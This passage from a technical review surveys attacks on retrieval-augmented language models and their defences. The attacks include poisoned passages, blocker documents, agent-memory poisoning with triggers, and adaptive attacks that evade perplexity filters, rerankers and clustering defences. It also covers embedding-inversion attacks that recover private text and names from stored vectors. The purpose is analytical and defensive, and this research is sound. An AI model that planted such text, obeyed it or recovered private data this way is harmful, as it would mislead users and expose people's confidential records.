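SilentRetrieval transfers to other encoders far more easily than the planted documents that Li and colleagues tested. Its passages reached the top ten for 57–73% of questions on five encoders that Qian had not used to build them. This is probably because each passage is mostly relevant text about one known question, so any competent encoder will place it near that question. Li and colleagues' documents had to match a range of unseen queries and depended on peculiarities of one encoder.

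### When chunking and reranking stop the attack

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested whether attacks still work when a system splits up the planted documents and reranks the results. They ran the PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and RAG Paradox attacks on three datasets and six language models. The attacks succeeded on 84–96% of questions in a system with neither step, but on 12–37% in a system with both.

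To explain the fall, Nie and colleagues measured how much of a document's similarity to the question remains in its best chunk. For the older attacks, with chunks of 128 characters, the share was typically about a third, as when a whole document scores 0.80 and its best chunk scores 0.26. The reranker then ranks chunks higher if they make sense alone and answer the question, and a fragment of an optimised document often does neither.

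An attacker who expects these steps can prepare for them. Nie and colleagues built an attack that tests each draft under several chunk sizes, shifts the chunk boundaries at random and includes a reranker's score in the objective. It succeeded on 89–96% of questions in the full system. Its success rate fell to 80–86% with 128-character chunks, and to 70–77% when the encoder processed the whole document before it was split into chunks, a method called late chunking. Late chunking helps the defender because each chunk's vector also reflects the text around it.

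When Nie and colleagues optimised only for retrieval, their attack's success with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 14%. Removing the reranker's score cut it to 56%, and removing the term that keeps each chunk coherent cut it to 43%. By these figures, coherence mattered more than the reranker's score, which Nie and colleagues call the most important component.

The protection may be weaker in ordinary systems, because many operators use chunks longer than the study's maximum of 512 characters, or perhaps 90 words. The fall for PoisonedRAG is also surprising, because each of the five Macungie texts is under 200 characters and could fit whole in a 256-character chunk. Each also answers the question directly, so a reranker should rank it highly. Chunking also failed to stop most of the attacks in Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter test. Operators would need to test chunking on their own systems before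 relying on it as a defence.

Qian found a much smaller effect from reranking, which lowered SilentRetrieval's success from 57.5% to 46.8%. The two studies differ mainly in the text that reaches the reranker. Qian's passages were about 100 tokens long, entered the index whole, and were mostly genuine text on the right subject. Nie and colleagues split up documents that had been optimised as a whole. Qian was testing whether readable text can get past filters and change an answer, while Nie and colleagues were testing whether an attack survives a change in the unit of retrieval. Neither study re-chunked SilentRetrieval's passages.

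### Refusals and poisoned memory

An attacker may only want to stop the system from answering. In 2024, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov described "blocker" documents that lead a model to reply that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe. Operators often make refusal easy, with good reason. For example, the prompt Jiao and colleagues used instructs the model to answer "I don't know" if the passages don't contain the answer. Tests that look for a specific false answer would miss this attack, because a refusal only shows up as lower accuracy.

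Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can have a similar weakness in their memory. Some agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve the most similar ones for each new task, so a planted record can influence what the agent does as well as what it writes. In AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024), the attacker optimises a trigger together with the planted records so that the agent is more likely to retrieve them when a request contains the trigger. Memory is harder to check than a document collection if the agent writes its own records, because a record based on a malicious web page may look the same as any other.

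### Controlling who can write

All these attacks fail if the attacker can't add text. An operator can restrict uploads to known staff, hold outside contributions for review and keep web pages in a separate index from internal documents. These measures don't slow down answers, but they take staff time and delay updates to the collection. A service that searches the open web can't apply them to most of its sources.

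Human review won't catch every planted passage. Qian asked three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia to judge 50 passages from each of three attacks. They thought 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages would survive an initial review, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for the attack of Zhong and colleagues. The test was small and left out the checks that Wikipedia's editors make on an account's history. In a larger comparison, people with research experience in language processing flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's passages and 7.3% of genuine ones. With 150 passages of each kind, that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064).

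A provenance record stores who added each document, when, and from what source. It lets the operator delete everything a compromised account contributed and limit how many passages from one source can enter a prompt, though it doesn't show whether a document is true. With a limit of one passage per source, only one of five PoisonedRAG texts from the same account could enter a prompt. An attacker who knows about the limit would need several accounts or websites that look independent. How well these controls work depends so much on the organisation that a laboratory success rate would be of little use.

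### Filtering by perplexity

A perplexity filter rejects text with very unusual wording. It takes little compute, because a small language model can score each document once, when it enters the collection. Qian's filter used a perplexity limit of 50 and caught 94.2% of the passages by Zhong and colleagues and 78.6% of PoisonedRAG's, but only 12.3% of GASLITE's and 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's. The same limit would reject nearly 5% of genuine passages, so the filter barely separates SilentRetrieval's text from ordinary text. At that rate, a collection of 361,000 passages would produce more than 15,000 false alarms.

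SilentRetrieval is an adaptive attack on this defence, because it optimises its wording to stay under the perplexity limit. A stricter filter wouldn't solve the problem. When Qian held the attack's perplexity below 30, it still succeeded on 49.2% of questions. A filter set at 30 would also reject a large share of genuine passages, whose perplexity averages 28.4.

In some cases the planted text is more predictable than genuine text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) measured an average perplexity of 143 for unaltered documents. Adding the user's question lowered it to between 100 and 119. The paper's own attack, AdvRAGgen, uses a trained language model to paraphrase a malicious document so that the encoder places it near the question. Its texts averaged 53 to 74. A filter that removes text with high perplexity would keep all of these. Both research teams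 used the same scoring model, GPT-2, yet their averages for ordinary text differ by a factor of five, so an operator can't reuse a perplexity limit set for someone else's collection.

Qian also had GPT-4 read the passages and flag suspicious ones. GPT-4 flagged 14.2% of SilentRetrieval's passages, while two detectors that learn or measure what normal documents look like flagged 31.6% and 34.2%.

### Changing how the retriever scores documents

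Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that make it harder for a few planted words to raise a document's rank. One of them, RAGPart, divides each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the vectors of different groups of fragments. With five fragments and groups of three, each document has ten averaged vectors. The system searches once for each grouping and keeps the documents that appear most often across the ten searches.

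Suppose an attacker has tampered with two of the five fragments. Nine of the ten groups contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. If one bad fragment isn't enough to shift a group's average embedding, the tampered document benefits in only three of the ten searches and loses the vote. Joining the text of the fragments before embedding it would be less safe, because one fragment of optimised text could then dominate the vector in nine groups. In the researchers' example of a million documents, building the index this way would also take about six times as much computation.

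RAGMask hides one short stretch of each search result at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If the similarity drops sharply, it deletes that stretch and ranks the documents again. This takes many encoder runs for every question. For 20 documents of 500 tokens each, hiding 25 tokens at a time requires 400 runs. RAGMask could also delete the sentence that answers the question, since hiding that sentence would lower a genuine document's similarity too.

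RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced attack success, which measured only whether the search returned a planted document, on two datasets with four encoders and four attacks. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, and RAGMask lost fewer of the relevant documents. To make the planted documents, Pathmanathan and colleagues added text to unrelated documents so that the search would retrieve them. They acknowledge that neither defence can stop a document that is about the question but gives a false answer, such as one stating that Berlin is the capital of France. PoisonedRAG and SilentRetrieval both plant documents of that kind.

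The tests also didn't include an attacker who optimised against the defences. The closest was a version of HotFlip that scatters its tokens through the whole document, and RAGPart withstood it. An attacker who separately moved each fragment's vector towards the question would be a harder test. The researchers also limited HotFlip's computing budget, and the attack had little success against the stronger encoders even without a defence.

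### Removing suspicious groups of passages

Jiao and colleagues' defence, GuardRAG, looks for passages that are unusually similar to one another, because five texts written to support the same false answer tend to have nearby vectors. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by distance. It then scores every group of three or more, giving higher scores to groups that are large, compact and close to the question, and removes the group with the highest score.

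The cut-off distance GuardRAG uses to separate groups of passages depends on the question. In one example, five planted passages wrongly claimed that a football federation had voted Peter Schmeichel the world's best defender in 1992. (It had voted him best goalkeeper.) Each planted passage was 0.32 to 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while the other passages were at least 0.61 from theirs. GuardRAG set the cut-off in the middle of that gap, at 0.49, so the five planted passages formed their own group.

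The method worked less well on the Macungie question. The largest gap was higher, between 0.57 and 0.82, so the cut-off was 0.70 and the five planted passages were grouped with four genuine ones. GuardRAG removed all nine and left only a page about apartments for rent. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory. Accuracy can therefore stay high even when the filter removes the genuine evidence, but a model couldn't rely on memory for questions about a company's private documents.

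On average over six language models, PoisonedRAG's texts succeeded against GuardRAG on 0.8–8% of questions, depending on the dataset, and on 5.7–16.2% when the attacker used the encoder's weights. Accuracy on unpoisoned collections was 90% but fell to 72% when Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, because genuine sources that agree can look like a coordinated attack. Each dataset contributed only 100 questions.

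Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. An attacker who split the five texts into a group of three and a group of two had a success rate of only 6%. A stronger attacker used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five texts that were less alike, and succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defence. Accuracy in that test was 64%.

A single planted passage is a more basic problem because GuardRAG only removes groups of at least three. It can't remove SilentRetrieval's passage unless genuine passages go with it. If several genuine passages agree closely and the planted one differs from them, GuardRAG might even help the attacker by removing the genuine group and keeping the planted one. Jiao and colleagues accept that the defence is unreliable when the search returns only a few planted texts, but they did not test this case.

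### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits how much any one passage can influence the answer. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and the system then combines the results, a method called isolate-then-aggregate. A majority vote is the simplest way to combine short answers.

Suppose that seven of ten passages support answer A, two support B and one gives no answer. An attacker who replaces two of A's passages with texts supporting B leaves A ahead by 5 to 4. Replacing three gives B the lead by 5 to 4. If A starts with a votes, its nearest rival has b and the attacker replaces r passages, A is certain to win only when

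a − r > b + r, or a − b > 2r

In the example a − b is 5, so the vote can withstand two replacements. This holds however well the attacker writes the texts, even if they know exactly how the vote works. The other defences described so far have no such guarantee against on-topic lies.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls no more than r of the retrieved passages. This is an assumption about the system's security that voting can't verify. One long planted document could supply several chunks, and so several votes, unless the system uses provenance records to count them as one. The software also has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Even then, the guarantee only preserves the answer that would have won without the attack, which may be false.

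The vote is also useful only if one answer starts with a clear lead. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the search would have to find many passages that each contain the full answer. Questions that combine facts from two documents are especially difficult, because neither document contains the full answer. The researchers also consider a separate model call for every passage too expensive for most services.

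Qian's results support the objection. With one planted passage among five, the attacker should lose the vote 4 to 1 if every genuine passage leads to the right answer. The attack still succeeded on 38.2% of questions, down from 57.5%, so the genuine passages must often have produced no answer or conflicting ones. Qian then combined the vote with a reranker and with hybrid retrieval, which matches keywords as well as comparing embeddings. The table gives SilentRetrieval's success rates.

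| Defence | Ordinary attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | Extra time per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5 | – | – |
| Reranker | 46.8 | 51.2 | 120 ms |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 41.5 | 44.1 | 120 ms |
| Vote over five passages | 38.2 | not tested | 5 times as long |
| Vote over ten passages | 31.4 | not tested | 10 times as long |
| All three, five passages | 25.6 | not tested | 6 times as long |
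| All three, ten passages | 21.3 | not tested | 11 times as long |

The best result, 21.3%, matches the rate for a planted passage containing no false claim. The full combination may therefore have removed nearly all of the attacker's influence, though the match could be a coincidence. The adaptive attacker included the reranker's score in the search for words, which took about 42 minutes per passage instead of 15. Qian tried this only against the smallest of three rerankers. The larger ones gave better protection against the ordinary attack but added more delay. The experiments measured the added time but not the effect on accuracy for questions that nobody had attacked.

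Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with RobustRAG, InstructRAG and ReliabilityRAG on HotpotQA, giving each the same ten passages. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support an answer, and ReliabilityRAG accounts for how reliable each passage appears. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of questions on which PoisonedRAG succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted | Seconds per question | Tokens per question |
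| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32 | 30 | 74 | 77 | – | – |
| RobustRAG | 30 | 33 | 33 | 62 | 12.0 | 1,476 |
| InstructRAG | 27 | 87 | 44 | 80 | 1.6 | 1,466 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16 | 46 | 18 | 48 | 11.3 | 1,979 |
| GuardRAG | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 7.7 | 408 |

RobustRAG helped Llama-2-13B considerably against three planted texts, but it did almost nothing for GPT-4o. A stronger model may already resist some false claims by comparing passages, which it can't do when it sees them one at a time. When five of the ten texts are planted, voting can't guarantee the right answer. InstructRAG made GPT-4o far more vulnerable in that case, perhaps because the model was explaining passages that mostly supported the false answer. GuardRAG did best throughout, but its developers designed it to stop these coordinated attacks.

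Defences appear to work less well when a single well-crafted passage is enough for the attack to succeed. Nie and colleagues ran their chunk-aware attack against InstructRAG and three other defences that check passages against one another or against the model's own knowledge. The attack still succeeded 65–86% of the time, down from 89–96%, although it had not been adapted to any of the four. They did not test GuardRAG or RobustRAG.

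### Detecting and tracing an attack

A defender who runs the language model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. RevPRAG, which Tan and colleagues published in 2025, looks for abnormal patterns in these numbers when the model answers from planted text. This could catch fluent lies that a perplexity filter misses, and it should need little extra computation per question because the model produces the activations anyway. But customers who use the model through an API normally can't see them. An attacker with a copy of the same open model could also try to write passages that produce normal-looking activations, so a detection rate on existing attacks doesn't show that the method would catch attacks designed to evade it.

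Once someone notices a false answer, the operator needs to find the passage responsible. A simple method is to remove the retrieved passages one at a time, asking the question again after each removal. With ten passages this takes ten more model calls, but only for the answer under investigation. If there is one planted text, removing it should restore the right answer. If there are five, the method can fail because at least four remain after each removal, and the operator then has to remove passages in groups. A system that already answers from each passage separately can list the passages that produced the false answer. The operator can then use provenance records to find the account or website behind them and anything else it has planted.

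## Recovering text from embeddings, and protecting stored vectors

Embedding inversion recovers private text from a collection's stored vectors, unlike corpus poisoning, which adds false text to the collection. Elaasar and Lopes point out that an organisation keeping only the vectors, perhaps to comply with a data-minimisation policy, may still hold recoverable text.

### Why recovery is possible

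A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a 32-token text needs at most about 500 bits. An embedding of 768 16-bit numbers holds 12,288 bits, almost 25 times as much. Real text needs fewer bits because some words are much more likely than others. If a language model has a perplexity of 30 on a text, each token carries about log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, and 32 tokens carry about 157.

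The vector is therefore large enough to represent every 32-token text differently, but an encoder may not do so. An encoder that returned the same vector for every text would reveal nothing about the text, even with the same vector size. A more realistic encoder might give all paraphrases of a sentence the same vector, which would hide the wording but not the meaning. Even if every text has a unique vector, the attacker still needs a practical way to find the right text among roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ candidates.

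Only experiments can show whether real encoders preserve a text's wording and whether an attacker can recover it. Morris and colleagues assume that two texts almost never share a vector. This is plausible because contrastive training pulls related texts together without requiring their vectors to coincide. If so, an attacker can check any guess by embedding it, and a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the stored vector confirms the guess.

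An attacker can recover text by checking guesses if the possible texts are few enough to list, and needs an inversion model only if they aren't. Suppose every record at a clinic names one of 1,000 patients and one of 200 diagnoses in a fixed sentence of ten tokens. An attacker who knows the sentence and both lists can embed all 200,000 combinations and look up each stolen vector among the results. At OpenAI's 2023 price of $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, this would cost 20 cents.

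### Training on millions of pairs

The most direct attack is to collect many texts with their vectors and train a decoder, a language model that generates a text from its vector. Song and Raghunathan recovered unordered sets of words in 2020, and GEIA, an attack that Li, Xu and Song published in 2023, generated whole sentences. When Morris and colleagues tested both methods on 32-token Wikipedia passages, each had a token F1 of about 50 out of 100 and recovered no passage exactly. The one-step decoder that Morris and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 67, also without an exact match.

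Vec2Text, which they introduced in the same 2023 paper, adds a second model that corrects the decoder's guess:

1. The decoder generates a first guess from the target vector e.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and receives its vector, ê.
3. The corrector takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and generates a new version.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving or the budget runs out.

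The difference e − ê indicates how the guess is wrong. If the guess has "Tuesday" where the original has "Monday", the difference should point roughly from texts about Tuesday towards texts about Monday. The corrector has learned from many examples which changes of wording produce which shifts in the embedding.

On the encoder GTR-base, fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly. The rate rose to 92% when the attack kept several guesses in each round and continued with those closest to the target. On OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the full attack recovered 60.9% of 32-token web passages.

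Morris and colleagues used five million passages to train their attack on the GTR encoder. They calculate that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens through OpenAI's API would have cost $35 in 2023, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs. Cost is therefore a weak barrier to attacking any encoder whose embeddings are sold to the public. But the attacker has to repeat the training for each encoder, and Vec2Text has to keep querying the encoder while inverting an embedding.

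*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that makes no queries during the inversion stage. The attack starts with a text in which every token is hidden. Guided by the target vector, a 78-million-parameter model then fills in and refines all positions together over eight steps. Because the model doesn't work from left to right, an early mistake doesn't necessarily distort everything after it.

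According to Xiao's own summary of the results, the model got 75–81% of tokens right in 32-token texts, depending on the encoder. If errors were independent, a model with 81.3% accuracy would recover a whole text perfectly only about once in 750 attempts. The attacker still needs about two million texts and their vectors to train the model. But after training, the encoder's provider can't slow the inversion with rate limits or see it in its logs.

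### Aligning a new encoder from a few pairs

An attacker who can't collect millions of pairs can train a decoder for a different encoder and then translate the stolen vectors into that encoder's format. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) trained a decoder on 150,000 public texts and their vectors from an encoder they controlled. This took three hours on one GPU and required no access to the target.

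The translation step uses a small number of texts whose vectors in the target system are known. Let the rows of E_V be these vectors, and let the rows of E_A be the vectors that the attacker's own encoder produces for the same texts. The attacker looks for a matrix W that makes E_V W as close as possible to E_A. Ordinary least squares gives

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the inverse doesn't exist, so the attacker uses a pseudoinverse instead. Multiplying a stolen vector by W gives approximately the vector that the attacker's encoder would have produced for the same text, so the decoder can use it. The attack works only to the extent that a linear map can relate the two encoders. With 1,000 pairs, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.95 with the true ones.

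Chen and colleagues score the recovered text mainly with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts to give a score from 0 to 100. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 38–46 on six encoders, including two from OpenAI. The decoder scored 54 on its own encoder's vectors, which sets a practical ceiling. Thirty pairs gave a score above 20. A single pair reveals very little, since it scored about 10 and random vectors scored 7, although Chen and colleagues call the single-pair attack partially successful.

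### Searching without any pairs

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSInvert, an attack that needs neither leaked pairs of texts and embeddings nor a decoder trained for the target encoder. An ordinary language model builds a text one token at a time. At each step, it proposes 30 likely next tokens for each of 30 partial texts, the encoder embeds all 900 results, and the attack keeps the 30 closest to the target vector. The first pass explores widely, and later passes look for variations on the best text so far.

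The search finds the right meaning more easily than the right wording. A correction model therefore compares the candidates and predicts the original text. The researchers trained it once, on 400 documents embedded with Contriever, and it also improved results on other encoders. On GTR, the model raised token F1 for 32-token web passages from 32 to 54.

With these settings, one pass over a 32-token text takes up to 900 × 32 = 28,800 embeddings, and ten passes take up to 288,000. That is far fewer than the five million pairs used to train Vec2Text, but the attacker has to repeat the search for every vector. At ten passes per text, the total exceeds five million after about 18 texts. ZSInvert therefore suits an attacker who wants a few particular documents, while someone who has stolen a whole database would do better with a trained decoder.

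*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries by combining this kind of search with alignment. A language model proposes continuations, a local encoder embeds them, and the attack sends only the most promising ones to the target encoder. It uses each batch of returned vectors to refit a matrix that maps local vectors into the target's space, so its estimates for the remaining candidates improve as the text grows. Each candidate's score combines its similarity to the target with the probability the language model assigns it, giving similarity more weight as the mapping becomes more accurate.

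Zero2Text needed an average of 2,180 queries per text. The early queries are only a few words long, so the total was about 14,000 tokens, which would have cost a small fraction of a cent at the 2023 price. On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, its ROUGE-L on web passages was 26, compared with 15 for ALGEN and 9 for Vec2Text. Kim and colleagues gave the two older attacks only 1,000 pairs from a different source, whereas Vec2Text usually has millions, so the comparison only shows how well the attacks work with little data.

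### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) sorts inversion attacks by the access they require and concludes that all those it compares need either the embedding model or leaked text–vector pairs. An operator might therefore hope to be safe by keeping the encoder secret and storing the texts separately from the vectors.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) weakens that hope. Its method, vec2vec, learns to convert one encoder's vectors into another's using a separate collection of vectors from each, without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. This is possible if different encoders arrange meanings in similar patterns. Someone with two unlabelled maps of the same cities, one turned and stretched, could match them by the pattern of the dots. Vec2vec converts vectors from both encoders into a shared space where their patterns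 line up.

In one test, vec2vec translated vectors into GTR's space with an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the real GTR vectors. For 99% of the translated vectors, the closest of 8,192 real GTR vectors was the correct match. The training and test texts both came from Natural Questions, so this was an easy case.

A similarity of 0.80 is enough to identify a text among known candidates but probably not to recover its exact words. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that Vec2Text loses most of its accuracy when random noise lowers the similarity of GTR vectors to 0.92. Translation errors may be less damaging than random noise, or a decoder could learn to allow for them. Even if an attacker can't recover the exact words, the topic of each document can be sensitive.

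### How the results compare

The table lists results from the attacks that produce text. Elaasar and Lopes retrained Vec2Text for newer encoders and ran a lighter version, with at most five rounds of correction and a single guess in each. The scores in the last column use different measures, so only rows with the same measure are comparable.

| Attack | Encoder | Texts | Length | Exact match (%) | Other score |
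| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vec2Text | GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0 | F1 99 |
| Vec2Text | ada-002 | Web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9 | F1 96 |
| Vec2Text | ada-002 | Web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0 | F1 84 |
| Vec2Text | GTR-base | Clinical notes | 32 tokens | 26.0 | F1 81 |
| Vec2Text, retrained | text-embedding-3-small | Health instructions | 60–80 characters | 47.4 | BLEU 63 |
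| Vec2Text, retrained | mistral-embed | Health instructions | 60–80 characters | 31.6 | BLEU 51 |
| Vec2Text, retrained | text-embedding-3-small | Computer code | 60–80 characters | 9.8 | BLEU 16 |
| Masked diffusion | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Multilingual web text | 32 tokens | – | Token accuracy 81 |
| ALGEN, 1,000 pairs | ada-002 | Web text | – | – | ROUGE-L 41 |
| ALGEN, 1,000 pairs | ada-002 | Passages from a new source | – | – | ROUGE-L 19 |
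| ZSInvert | GTR-base | Web passages | 32 tokens | – | F1 54 |
| ZSInvert | GTE-Qwen2 | Company emails | 32 tokens | – | F1 22 |
| Zero2Text | text-embedding-3-small | Medical abstracts | up to 32 tokens | – | ROUGE-L 26 |

These numbers don't show which encoder leaks most. GTR was the easier target in the original Vec2Text tests, but in Elaasar and Lopes's tests it had the lowest exact-match rate in every category. The two studies used different OpenAI encoders, training texts and search settings. Elaasar and Lopes also trained each model only once, so another run could change the ranking.

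The high rate for health instructions may also overstate how much text the decoder recovers from the vectors. Many of the instructions begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder could guess with little help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not test a decoder without the right vector, so it isn't clear how much of the rate comes from such guesses.

### Names and topics

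An attacker can learn a lot from an embedding without recovering the exact text. The clinical notes came from a public research database, and other researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered the patient's or doctor's full name in 89%. The one-step decoder recovered full names in only 11%, so the correction loop accounted for most of the recovered names. Specialised terms such as "hypoxic" were the hardest to recover, and some names came back slightly wrong, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

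ZSInvert shows a larger gap between matching the original words and leaking information. On emails from the former energy company Enron, its token F1 with the encoder GTE-Qwen2 was only 22, but GPT-4 classified 92% of the reconstructions as leaking information. In one case, the garbled output still mentioned St Lucie, printing and a picture that was making money, which were the main points of the email. The test was lenient because GPT-4 only classified whether a reconstruction leaked any information, so a correct guess at the general topic could count as much as a name.

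ALGEN reveals fewer specific details. It often shows who or what a text is about but gets the particulars wrong. Chen and colleagues used software to find names, places, dates and numbers in the original and recovered texts, then measured the overlap. With vectors from OpenAI, the F1 score was 34 for organisations, 14 for dates and 22 overall.

Passwords are a harder test, because most have no meaning for an encoder to represent. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* tried Vec2Text on passwords from a 2015 leak and recovered a fraction of even the difficult ones. The vectors must therefore retain some spelling as well as meaning.

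### Longer texts and unfamiliar subjects

The rate of exact recovery falls quickly as texts get longer, partly because every token must be right. If an attack gets each token right 97% of the time and errors are independent, it perfectly recovers 0.97³² ≈ 38% of 32-token texts but only 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 2% of 128-token texts. The first figure is close to the 40.6% that Morris and colleagues measured without the wider search, when token F1 was 97.

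Individual tokens also become harder to recover as the text gets longer, because a vector of the same size has to represent more of it. In tests on public datasets, Vec2Text's token F1 was 99 for questions of about 16 tokens, 86 for web passages of 72 tokens and 52 for news articles cut off at 128 tokens. Many operators store longer chunks, of a few hundred words. These results suggest an attacker would usually recover fragments and topics from such chunks.

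ZSInvert's F1 stayed near 50 as text length increased from 16 to 128 tokens, although the similarity between the recovered and original vectors fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Longer texts share more common words by chance, which may have kept F1 from falling.

The datasets that Morris and colleagues used differ in both length and subject, but two have passages of similar length, which makes the effect of subject easier to see. Web passages similar to the training data averaged 72 tokens, and passages from a climate fact-checking dataset averaged 73. BLEU was 60 on the web passages and 45 on the climate passages, while token F1 fell only from 86 to 83, so the unfamiliar subject damaged phrasing more than word choice. Zero2Text, which has no training set, did about equally well on web passages and medical abstracts with OpenAI's encoders.

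When Chen and colleagues applied an English decoder to vectors of French texts, it often produced English with roughly the right meaning. Measures based on matching words count this as a failure, although an attacker who doesn't read French might prefer it.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* replicated Vec2Text using the original team's released weights. The results support the main claims and confirm that Vec2Text is sensitive to length. The replicators describe the discrepancies as minor and attribute them to other model weights and dataset splits that the original team had not released. Elaasar and Lopes trained their models from scratch and got lower rates, but they used a lighter search and different texts, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 92%.

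### Adding noise

The simplest protection is to add a small random number to each coordinate before storing the vector. Let z be the original vector and σ the typical size of the noise. The stored vector is

y = z + ε, where each coordinate of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

In 768 dimensions with σ = 0.01, the noise ε has a length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, more than a quarter of the length of a unit vector. But search uses only the vector's dot product with a query q, and if q has length 1, the noise changes that score by ε·q, typically about 0.01. A decoder has to use all the coordinates together, so the noise degrades its output far more than it degrades search.

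Morris and colleagues measured this difference on GTR. Noise at σ = 0.01 lowered search quality by an average of 2% over 15 datasets, and it lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score by 87%. However, they had trained the attack on clean vectors and did not adapt it to the noise.

Wang and colleagues built an attack for noisy vectors. Retraining Vec2Text on these vectors helps only a little, because its correction loop then compares a noisy target with a guess that has its own noise. The noise in their difference has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 if only one were noisy. As the guess improves, the useful part of the difference shrinks, and the corrector increasingly responds to noise.

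Their attack, DAEI, therefore cleans both vectors first. The cleaning network h never sees a clean vector during training. It minimises a formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which has the same average value as the true squared error:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here d is the number of dimensions, and div h(y), the divergence, measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. A network that returns its input unchanged has a divergence of d, so the formula gives 0 + 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², the average squared length of the noise. The network can lower this value by removing variation that looks like noise, but the first term penalises it for moving its output too far from the data.

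The table gives results for 32-token texts embedded with GTR, with both scores out of 100.

| Vectors and attack | BLEU | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean vectors, Vec2Text | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Noisy vectors, Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Noisy vectors, Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58.1 |
| Noisy vectors, DAEI | 48.8 | 77.2 |

DAEI thus undoes most of the protection at the noise level that barely affects search. It also worked on texts from five unfamiliar sources, though less well on news. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.02 lowered DAEI's F1 only to 72, and Morris and colleagues found that noise above 0.01 severely harms search. An attacker who can query the encoder without the noise should have an easier task than DAEI does, because they can use ordinary training on matching clean and noisy vectors.

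An operator who adds noise to vectors should do so once and store the result. If the system adds fresh noise each time it releases the same vector, an attacker can average the copies. Averaging 100 copies reduces the noise to a tenth of its original level.

Two studies of ZSInvert disagree. Zhang and colleagues report that its F1 on GTR stayed at 54 with noise of σ = 0.01, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 15. The attacker in Zhang's study could get clean vectors for its guesses, while every query in Wang's study returned a noisy one. That difference may explain part of the gap, but the studies also used different texts.

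Rounding the coordinates has a similar effect to adding noise. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* found that storing each number in 8 bits made Vec2Text less effective while preserving search quality, and recommends it as simpler than adding noise. But 768 numbers at 8 bits each still hold 6,144 bits, twelve times what a 32-token text needs. Rounding probably weakened the attack because Vec2Text had been trained on unrounded vectors. An adaptive attacker could round the training vectors in the same way, so the result doesn't establish that rounding is safe.

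### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces an arbitrary amount of noise with a mathematical guarantee. For embeddings, researchers often use a version that depends on distance. A random procedure M meets it if, for any two vectors x and x′ and any set of outputs S,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·D(x, x′)) × P[M(x′) ∈ S]

where D is the distance between the vectors and ε is the privacy budget. A small ε means that an observer can barely tell nearby vectors apart. Texts with similar meanings then hide one another, while distant texts remain distinguishable enough for search. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) lists several earlier schemes. Some add noise to the finished vector, some to the vectors of individual tokens, and one also hides random words before encoding.

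Kim and colleagues tested two such mechanisms on medical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small. Zero2Text's ROUGE-L fell from 26 to about 14 at the strongest setting, compared with 10 for a random-noise baseline. It hardly fell at the weakest setting. They do not report how any of the settings affected search quality.

The privacy budgets in that test were far too large for the guarantee to provide much protection. Kim and colleagues set ε in proportion to the number of dimensions, and their strongest setting was ε = 0.25 × 1,536 = 384. For two vectors at a distance of 0.5, the formula allows one to be up to e¹⁹² times as likely as the other to produce a given output. Any protection at this level comes from the noise itself, which an adaptive attacker could try to remove.

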